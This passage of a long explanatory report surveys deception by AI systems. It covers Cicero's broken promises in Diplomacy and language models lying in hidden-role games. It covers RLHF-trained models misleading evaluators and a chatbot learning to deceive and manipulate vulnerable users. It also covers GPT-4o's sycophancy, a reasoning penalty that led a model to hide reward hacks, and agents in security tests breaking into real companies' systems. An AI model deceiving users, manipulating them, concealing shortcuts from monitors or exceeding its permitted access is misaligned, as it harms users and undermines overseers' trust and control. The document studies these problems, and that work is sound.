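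Stratego is a board game in which each player tries to capture the other's flag, and neither can see the ranks of the other's pieces until they fight. DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, learned the game by self-play alone and won 84 per cent of its 50 ranked games against expert human players. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a low-ranking scout, as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece. The opponent brought up a spy, which can capture the highest-ranking piece but loses to a scout, and the scout captured it.

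These bluffs are clear cases of functional deception, since they pay only because the opponent can't tell them from real strength.

### Why a bluff at the table wrongs nobody

Poker players accept rules that let anyone bet on any hand. A player who bets therefore isn't promising anything about their cards, and everyone has the same right to bluff. Players who lose to a bluff lose a stake they chose to risk in a game they understood.

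Players consent only to what the rules allow, which excludes marked cards and secret signals between partners. People who don't know they are in a game, such as a supplier who lowers a price because of an invented rival offer, haven't agreed to be deceived.

Diplomacy's rules allow players to break promises as well as bluff. Seven players, each commanding a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and no agreement is binding. Everyone who plays has therefore accepted that others may break promises about their moves. The dispute about Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, matters mainly because its makers said they had made it honest, and critics say they failed.

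### How Cicero chose its words

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It averaged a score of 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Cicero produced its messages and moves in these steps:

1. A planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's own best move.
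2. From the moves that the other player was reasonably likely to make, the planner selected the one that would help Cicero most.
3. A language model wrote possible messages to fit that pair of moves, which the researchers called the intent.
4. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position.
5. After every message sent or received, the planner started again. At the end of the turn, Cicero played its latest plan.

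The language model learned from 12.9 million messages by human players, some of whom were lying. The researchers therefore labelled each message with the moves it seemed to describe, so a false promise of support was labelled "support". When training the labelling program, they left out the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest. They found these by estimating how likely a player was to complain at the start of the next turn, with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The language model thus learned to match words to a plan, and during play it received Cicero's real plan.

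Experts judged 93 per cent of unfiltered messages in 126 test situations to be consistent with the plan. The filter for contradictions caught about 65 per cent of the contradictory messages in a test that contained only 20.

In sensitive situations, another filter estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight possible messages and discarded the three that would leave Cicero worst off. Brown and colleagues compare the problem of revealing plans to rock-paper-scissors, in which nobody should announce that they will play rock. The filter could therefore discard messages that revealed a planned attack, even though Cicero's makers wanted it to tell the truth.

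### A sincere promise can still be broken

Suppose Cicero is playing France and tells England that it plans to leave the English Channel. Two minutes later Germany offers to help attack England, and Cicero's planner finds that attacking is now better, so Cicero attacks. The message to England was accurate when Cicero sent it, but England learns of the change only when the moves appear.

Cicero did have some reason to keep its word. For its own move, the planner maximised

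expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability that a human would make that move after the same conversation)

People who have just promised to withdraw usually do, so breaking the promise lowers the second term. If they keep such a promise 99 times in 100 and attack once, the penalty for attacking is 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. An outright win scores 1 and the average player scores one seventh, so Cicero would break the promise to gain about a tenth of an average score.

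The planner also did not account for how its messages might affect its relationships later in the game. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, who worked on Cicero, as saying that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was poor at judging the long-term damage from a lie. The same weakness would have made it poor at judging the damage from a broken promise.

The team described such reversals as changes of mind. Mike Lewis, who helped build Cicero and was lead author on the 2017 bargaining experiment, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though it sometimes changed its mind. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, gave the same explanation. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, added there that Cicero had only ever "lied" by accident. Goff told Vice, for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that Cicero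 played better when it was honest and usually answered direct questions honestly, but had learned not to volunteer information.

This defence is fair for single messages, but England is still just as badly misled. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes, argued that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". Branwen suspected that training had taught Cicero to choose honest statements that would later lead to profitable betrayals. That is possible, but Cicero's self-play contained no conversations, so its training could not directly reward a misleading sentence, whereas the training of the 2017 bargaining agents could. The filter that compared messages by their effects is a likelier explanation for how misleading ones got through.

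### The case that Cicero lied

Park and colleagues searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They give several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

Park and colleagues' main example is what they call premeditated deception. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of plan, because Cicero allied with England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

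*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, examines the same messages and finds a little more room for doubt. Cicero first *asked* Germany which of them should move into the North Sea. It then agreed to support England there. Finally, it told Germany to move in and mentioned that England thought it had Cicero's support. The planner could have changed its plan between messages, so each could have been true when Cicero sent it. The essay calls this reading hair-splitting and says the effect on the other player is what counts.

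The essay is right about how to judge what happened to England. But a planned betrayal, a series of changed plans and a faulty message from the language model would each need a different fix, and the transcript can't fully distinguish them. The best evidence would be the software's plan when it promised to support England.

Two other examples are simpler betrayals. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it first. Both betrayals fit the makers' account of changing plans. Cicero's reply to Russia is weak evidence of its reasons, because the planner gave the language model moves to talk about but no reasons for them.

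In the last example, Cicero's systems went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, and it can't be excused as a change of plan. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. A more ordinary explanation is that people write such things in online games and the language model copied them. Brown and colleagues had blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop invented remarks about personal life and similar matters, but this one evidently got through.

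The players were also deceived into believing that they faced a person, but people were responsible for that deception, not Cicero. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell the league's players that Cicero was in their games. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they knew that some players in an earlier experiment had tried to find the program in order to attack it. They told everyone afterwards and asked for consent before publishing any conversations. The players had agreed to a game that involves lying about troop movements, but that didn't mean they had agreed to be misled about whether an opponent was human.

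Hand-picked examples show that Cicero could mislead people despite its makers' efforts to prevent this, but they don't show how often it did so in the 5,277 messages it sent in the league. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it win one game overwhelmingly, but a transcript can't show how that game would have gone without the deception.

### Counting lies and broken promises

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. They told the players that a program was taking part. Players marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. Software also extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves that followed.

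| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient thought it was a lie | Software detected a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | not applicable | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | not applicable | 0.57% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, while the software caught it breaking its word half as often.

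The suspicions are poor evidence of whether Cicero lied, though they are good evidence of how far people trusted it. Players marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted five of them. Picking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three. In a sample from four games, experts agreed with only 5 of 289 accusations. Players also knew that a program was present and became good at recognising it, which may have made them more suspicious.

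The software's count of broken commitments is a more relevant measure, but a rough one. About half of the broken commitments it reported were real (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71 per cent of those that experts identified. For Cicero and people to be equally unreliable per message, the software's precision would have to be about twice as high for Cicero as for people, but the researchers do not report the two figures separately. The software also misses false offers of alliance, which human liars often make, and can't distinguish a planned betrayal from an unannounced change of plan.

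The comparison depends on counting by message, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages as a human player did. The software detected about 1.3 broken commitments per player per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people, including those made to other copies of Cicero. By that measure, Cicero was about as reliable as the people it played, so the result doesn't support calling it either an "expert liar" or especially honest.

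Lying also doesn't seem to explain why Cicero won. It won 20 of the 24 games but persuaded people to change their moves in only 10.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 21.1 per cent when people tried to persuade each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which some could send normal messages, some only messages about moves, and some only random messages from old games. The kind of message made no significant difference to the results. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best kind of message added 0.2. Messages might matter more in games against people.

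Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". His criticism seems too harsh, given how seldom the software detected Cicero breaking a commitment. But if May is even partly right, some of Cicero's false statements served no strategy.

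### Language models in Diplomacy and hidden-role games

In newer experiments, general-purpose language models do all the planning, talking and moving. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had models play France in eight games each. One judging model picked out their promises and another checked these against the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2 per cent.

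These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, which is a share of all messages, including small talk. The figures also count failures to act, so a model that forgot a promise or got an order wrong looks the same as one that betrayed another player on purpose. Models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack. Keeping those promises requires a correct order, while staying neutral may only require leaving someone alone, so the pattern is consistent with either incompetence or betrayal.

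*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tries to separate the two. Nine models announced what they would do in simple games and then chose an action, and the study reports that they easily broke their promises out of self-interest. A judging model then scored the written reasoning in 20,428 such cases, on a scale from never mentioning the announcement to weighing matters such as whether others can see the choice. The distinction is useful as long as the written reasoning reflects what led to the choice.

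Changing the rules can remove the opportunity to break agreements. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes simpler Diplomacy agents that could agree on joint moves through binding contracts. The game enforces these contracts, so an agent can't break one even if it would gain by doing so.

Social deduction games such as Mafia and Werewolf reward lying, because a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others talk and vote to find them. Park and colleagues describe experiments with a similar game, Hoodwinked, in which GPT-4 killed another player, claimed to have been in the bathroom and accused the witness of framing it. More advanced models usually did better at such denials. But the rules made one player a killer who could win only by avoiding detection, so the lie shows that GPT-4 can deceive, not that it tends to lie unprompted.

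Measuring how well a model lies is difficult. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave a model transcripts of Mafia games without the players' roles and asked it to find the mafia. They treated lower accuracy as a sign of better deception by the mafia, and conclude that language models' deception is sophisticated enough to be a risk. But a player can also escape notice by being bland, which this measure would count as skilful deception.

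Deceiving people in conversation is harder to learn from wins and losses than bluffing in poker. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that training on wins and losses alone did not reliably improve models at these games. As with the bargaining agents, the final result doesn't show which remarks helped, and teammates or luck may also have decided the game. The models improved when the researchers also rewarded them for reading other players and influencing them, and people then rated them as more persuasive. Designers can therefore get a better manipulator by rewarding influence directly, even where rewarding victory alone does not reliably work.

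### Whether deception learned in games carries over

A poker program cannot bluff outside the game, since it can only fold, call or bet. Cicero could talk, but its planner worked only for Diplomacy. The concern is greater for general-purpose language models, because the same network that plays Werewolf may later advise a customer or report on its own work.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, then tests whether what they learn carries over to Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. Lying is allowed in all six games, so even complete success would show only that the models had learned to play hidden-role games in general.

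Park and colleagues cite some evidence from richer fictional settings, the text adventures of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. An agent in these games earns points for reaching goals, whether ethically or unethically. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restraints reached the most goals and behaved unethically most often, though they were still playing the kind of game they had trained on.

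A model trained to win at Werewolf could learn that lying is acceptable only within certain games, as most people do, or it could learn that false statements are a good way to win. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to win at Werewolf and another to win at a game without lying, such as chess. They would then give both copies ordinary work in which false statements would help them but nobody had agreed to be deceived. If the Werewolf copy lied more, the deception would have carried over from the game.

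A model that learned the first lesson could still go wrong if it mistook real work for a game. Claude Fable 5 made an excuse for skipping a payment to a simulated customer, and acting on the same excuse with a real customer would do harm.

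## When approval or engagement is the proxy

When human approval is the score, the person a system might mislead is also the person who rewards it. The system can then score higher either by doing better work or by making its work look better than it is, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

### The hand in front of the camera

A well-known early case comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train programs on people's judgements instead of a handwritten reward. In this early form of RLHF, people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the one that came closer to the goal. The program began by acting at random. As it improved, the software selected more pairs for people to compare, choosing those where its estimate of which clip was better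 was least certain.

The method worked well for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

Another simulated robot was trained to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which on a flat screen looked like a grasp. The evaluators approved, so training reinforced the pose. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

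The robot had no concept of a camera or of anyone watching. It tried many positions and probably found this one before a real grasp, because putting a hand in front of a ball is easier than closing the hand around it. The pose still counts as functional deception, because evaluators who could see the gap between the hand and the ball would not have rewarded it.

### When the judge sees only part of the work

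AI assistants now search websites, run commands and edit files, and their users see little of this. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a system learns from RLHF when the judge sees only part of what happened.

Their judge forms a belief about what the system did from whatever is visible, then prefers the attempt that seems more valuable. RLHF therefore trains the system to raise its apparent value, which is related to its true value by

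apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the judge overestimates the system's attempts and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them.

An assistant that installs software shows how approval and the user's interests can differ. Suppose half of its attempts fail, and it can either show the error message or hide it. Hiding it is slightly worse for the user, who doesn't learn that anything is wrong. A judge who sees no message at all assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant never having tried, which is worth 0.

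| Outcome | True value | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 6 | 6 |
| It fails and the error shows | −2 | −2 |
| It fails and the assistant hides the error | −3 | −3p |

An assistant that shows its errors has an average true value of 2, compared with 1.5 for one that hides them. But a judge who puts p at 0.1 rates the hiding assistant 2.85 on average. Hiding errors gets the higher rating until p reaches two thirds, so the judge would have to be very suspicious of silence to remove the incentive to hide them.

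Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better than a reference policy while causing the judge to overestimate its performance more. They call the opposite fault overjustification, in which a system gives up real value so that the judge underestimates its performance less. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A software assistant might fill the screen with unwanted detail for the same reason. Making judges more suspicious can therefore lead systems to make tiresome displays of effort instead of hiding failures.

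Their main theorem compares a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because a policy with more apparent value and less true value than another must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, that the judge compares attempts consistently, though with some noise, and that the judge's beliefs don't change as the system learns. Real users who had been fooled by a hidden failure would probably start checking, which would make hiding failures less effective. At the extreme, a perfectly rational judge who knew exactly how the system behaved would value it correctly on average without watching it at all, but no real judge knows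 that.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on simulated judges, while Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used about 150 hours of human evaluation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether ordinary training would make small language models of the time more misleading, even if nobody had designed the reward or the instructions to do that.

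In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers already knew the right answers, and the evaluators did not know whether the output they were judging came from a model before or after RLHF.

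For the reading task, the researchers trained one version on a reward learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human verdicts on programs to learn a reward for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. That reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other.

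| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

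Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented statistics that readers found authoritative. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One wrong program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. A wrong program written for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but usually failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

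These figures support less than the paper's title suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defended the set-up as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded. According to another comment there, an AI model searched the code and found that the software had cut some inputs short, though the person who ran the search had not checked this. A model that can't see the part of a passage containing the answer can hardly learn to answer better, so its main remaining way to raise its score is to argue more persuasively.

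The bugs don't change the fact that the evaluators approved more of the wrong answers, but the critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF was responsible. The programming result has a further weakness, because its reward came from two easy tests and involved no human approval. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Micah Carroll, one of the three, had already helped produce separate evidence of this.

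### Training on the users themselves

That evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues used feedback from a chatbot's users instead of paid evaluators. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, which included therapy-like chats, help with bookings, advice on personal decisions and political questions. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on conversations with high and low ratings.

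The chatbot reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through. It encouraged a user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

In another version, only 2 per cent of the users responded well to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Suppose an ordinary reply scores 0.6 with every user, and a manipulative one scores 0.9 with a susceptible user and 0.2 with anyone else. The chatbot then gets the highest total score by manipulating only the susceptible users.

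| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everybody | 0.214 |
| Manipulate nobody | 0.600 |
| Manipulate only the susceptible 2% | 0.606 |

Manipulating only susceptible users raises the average rating very little, so a developer who watched only that average would barely notice the change. Training can still produce this behaviour because manipulative replies score much higher than honest ones in conversations with those users. A developer who sampled conversations at random would also see good behaviour about 49 times in 50.

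The training needed only ratings that varied from user to user, and messages that gave some clue to who was who, for the model to learn to treat vulnerable people differently in a way that looks predatory. Real people may give fainter clues than the simulated users did and may reward different things, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentive than about the danger to any actual group of users.

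### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A version of this problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised a decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for flattery and undue agreement by a model. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of automatic tests had looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had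 no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the update anyway.

Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons. Still, the episode is important evidence that the problem occurs outside toy experiments. The trial users' approval was also a poor check for the problem, because the update had optimised something close to it.

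People can give higher approval to replies that leave them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had about 1,600 people discuss personal conflicts with a model or read its replies. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained a model on such ratings would be training it to do this harm, even if nobody there knew about it.

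### Indifference to truth

A flatterer may know the truth and avoid it, or may have no interest in it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that suits the occasion but shows no concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a measurement in *Machine Bullshit*. They asked a model privately how likely a claim was to be true, looked at whether it made the claim to a user, and calculated

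bullshit index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's private estimates and its public claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the estimates perfectly. It is also 0 if the model always asserts the opposite of what it thinks, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on the truth. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with what the model thinks is true.

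In one of their settings, an assistant advised shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it wrongly gave a positive answer about 21 per cent of the time before RLHF and about 85 per cent afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, such answers rose from about 12 to about 68 per cent. The model's private estimates did not lose accuracy to a similar degree, so ignorance doesn't explain the change. The model also made more statements that were true but misleading, like Mary's answer to John about her ex-boyfriend's illness.

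The shopping assistant had reached the fourth step on the scale from accident to malevolence, although indifference to truth sounds like only the second. Its errors tended to please the shopper, but a shopper who knew the facts would not have rewarded them. A model can be indifferent to whether a claim is true and still respond strongly to whether people like it. The main reservation is that the index treats a model's answer to a private question as its belief, though that answer can vary with the question's wording.

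### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company that notices its model misleading people can change the training, as OpenAI did, but it is less free to do so if its rivals would then take its customers. Batu El and James Zou (2025) studied this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience of people choosing between competing texts, and the researchers trained the two models on the texts that won.

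| Contest | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the instructions told the models to be truthful and stick to the facts they had been given. Prompt instructions compete with the behaviour that training has reinforced, and here the score depended only on the audience's choice.

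These are all relative changes. An increase of 188.6 per cent nearly triples the rate of disinformation, but the rate can still be low if it started low. The audience was also a language model, whose choices may differ from people's, and the models writing the texts could have learned what persuades that model specifically. The table also doesn't show that the falsehoods won the extra votes and sales. Livelier writing might have won them, with the false claims as a by-product. A better test would have the same audience choose between pairs of texts that are identical except for a false claim in one of them.

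A single chatbot with no rivals would also face the basic incentive. Competition makes the incentive harder to resist, because an honest seller who loses customers to a dishonest one may go out of business before benefiting from a good reputation.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies have used a related proxy, engagement, for much longer and on far more people. Their ranking software predicts which posts a user will click on, share, like or reply to, and puts those near the top. The software can harm people through what it shows them without deceiving anyone, since it usually writes nothing itself.

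Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 and published the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the posts that the algorithm put at the top of the feed and the most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets, including how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see it.

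Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side. Among political posts in the chronological feed, the figures were 52 and 38 per cent. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts.

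Engagement was therefore a fair proxy for what users wanted in general, but a poor one for political posts. People reply to posts that infuriate them, and the ranking counted those replies as successes. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But the new ranking may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side, which would make users' stated wishes an imperfect proxy too for anyone who values exposure to opposing views.

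### Whether recommenders change what people want

The Twitter experiment compared posts, so it doesn't show how months of such posts affect a person. Stuart Russell has gone much further, claiming that software rewarded for clicks will learn to change people's preferences until they become easier to predict. If he is right, engagement ranking resembles the robot hand, because the system raises its score by changing the person who judges it.

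Whether a recommender has an incentive to make its users more predictable depends on how much its training rewards later clicks. A system that gets credit only for the next click gains nothing from making a user more predictable next month, though it may still change the user as a side effect. With a discount factor close to 1, later clicks count nearly as much as the next one, so a post that makes someone easier to please can be worth showing even if few people click on it today. Carroll, Russell and colleagues demonstrated this effect of long-term rewards on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), and showed that a penalty for unwanted shifts could reduce them.

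Studies of real people disagree about how much feeds change opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how much partisan hostility about 1,250 people saw over ten days. This shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, but switching back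 had no comparable effect. Users had started following conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed, and kept following them after switching back. That may help explain the null result on Facebook, where people had already used an algorithmic feed for years.

Recommenders can evidently change some people's opinions. For Russell's claim to be true, the software must also favour such changes *because* they bring in more clicks, and none of these experiments tested that. A researcher with access to a platform could give one group a ranking trained on the next click and another group one trained on engagement over several months. If the long-term ranking moved people further towards whatever kept them clicking, that would support Russell's claim.

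### Would better-informed judges remove the incentive?

The obvious reply to most of these cases is that the judges knew too little. Judges won't reward a false appearance if they can see through it, so developers could give judges more information or reward honesty directly.

There is good evidence that better information helps. The white lines were enough to stop the robot hand from faking a grasp. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were really correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two language models argued for opposite answers in front of a person who could not read the passage they were debating. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after the debates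 and 60 per cent of the time without them.

People can also rate advice after seeing how it turned out, instead of immediately. An earlier study by some of the *Machine Bullshit* researchers simulated this. A shopper who has opened the box knows whether the product has the promised feature, so a false promise no longer earns a good rating. Models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. The method works less well for advice whose effects take years to appear or can never be checked.

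Even in theory, better information about the judge is not always enough to prevent deception. Lang and colleagues gave their learning software an exact description of what the judge could see and believe. The software then found the truly best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, it went on hiding errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback from that judge could have shown that suppressing them was worse.

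Another proposal, from Harris (2026), is to replace human judgement in the reward with purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If a system can win resources both by being capable and by deceiving its evaluators, and the two advantages add up, selection favours systems that do both. However, an objective criterion removes the incentive to deceive only if it also covers what people care about. The two easy tests in Wen's programming experiment were objective, and the model trained on them still wrote programs that misled the students.

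To reward honesty directly, someone has to decide what is honest. Williams and colleagues had a second language model screen out manipulative replies during training, and in other runs they mixed in ordinary safety training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the screening missed. Detectors that examine a model's internal workings can also fail. Wen and colleagues tested one that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on models that had become misleading through RLHF.

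### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see more of the work. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

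Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 per cent fall was in words and phrases related to reward hacking, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would then have concluded that hacking was decreasing when it was increasing.

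The model didn't need a plan to conceal anything. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut lost points, so training favoured leaving the shortcut out, much as it had favoured the hidden error message. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both were research-scale results, and the penalised run was small and not part of any production model. Google gives the penalised run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

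Honesty training can avoid this problem if admitting a fault is not penalised. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model finish its task and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the task. Across tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in only 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

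This is the most encouraging result for direct honesty training, because a model that has taken a shortcut can earn a further reward by admitting it. But a confession does not undo the shortcut, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The honesty reward also depends on the judgment of another language model, which may reward a partial confession as much as a full one if it can't tell them apart.

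## Damage done by agents pursuing an assigned task

In most of the experiments so far, only simulated customers and suppliers lost anything. But in 2026, language-model agents taking security tests broke into the systems of real companies. Their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had not asked them to, and both investigated why it happened.

### Four exercises that reached real companies

Anthropic measures its Claude models' computer security skills partly through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag, from a target machine. In four exercises built by the same outside partner, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. In each run, the model worked for 10 to 34 hours without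 human intervention and without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models.

In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described what the models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code repository. Fifteen outside computers ran it before the repository removed it, within an hour, and the model got into a security company's live database.
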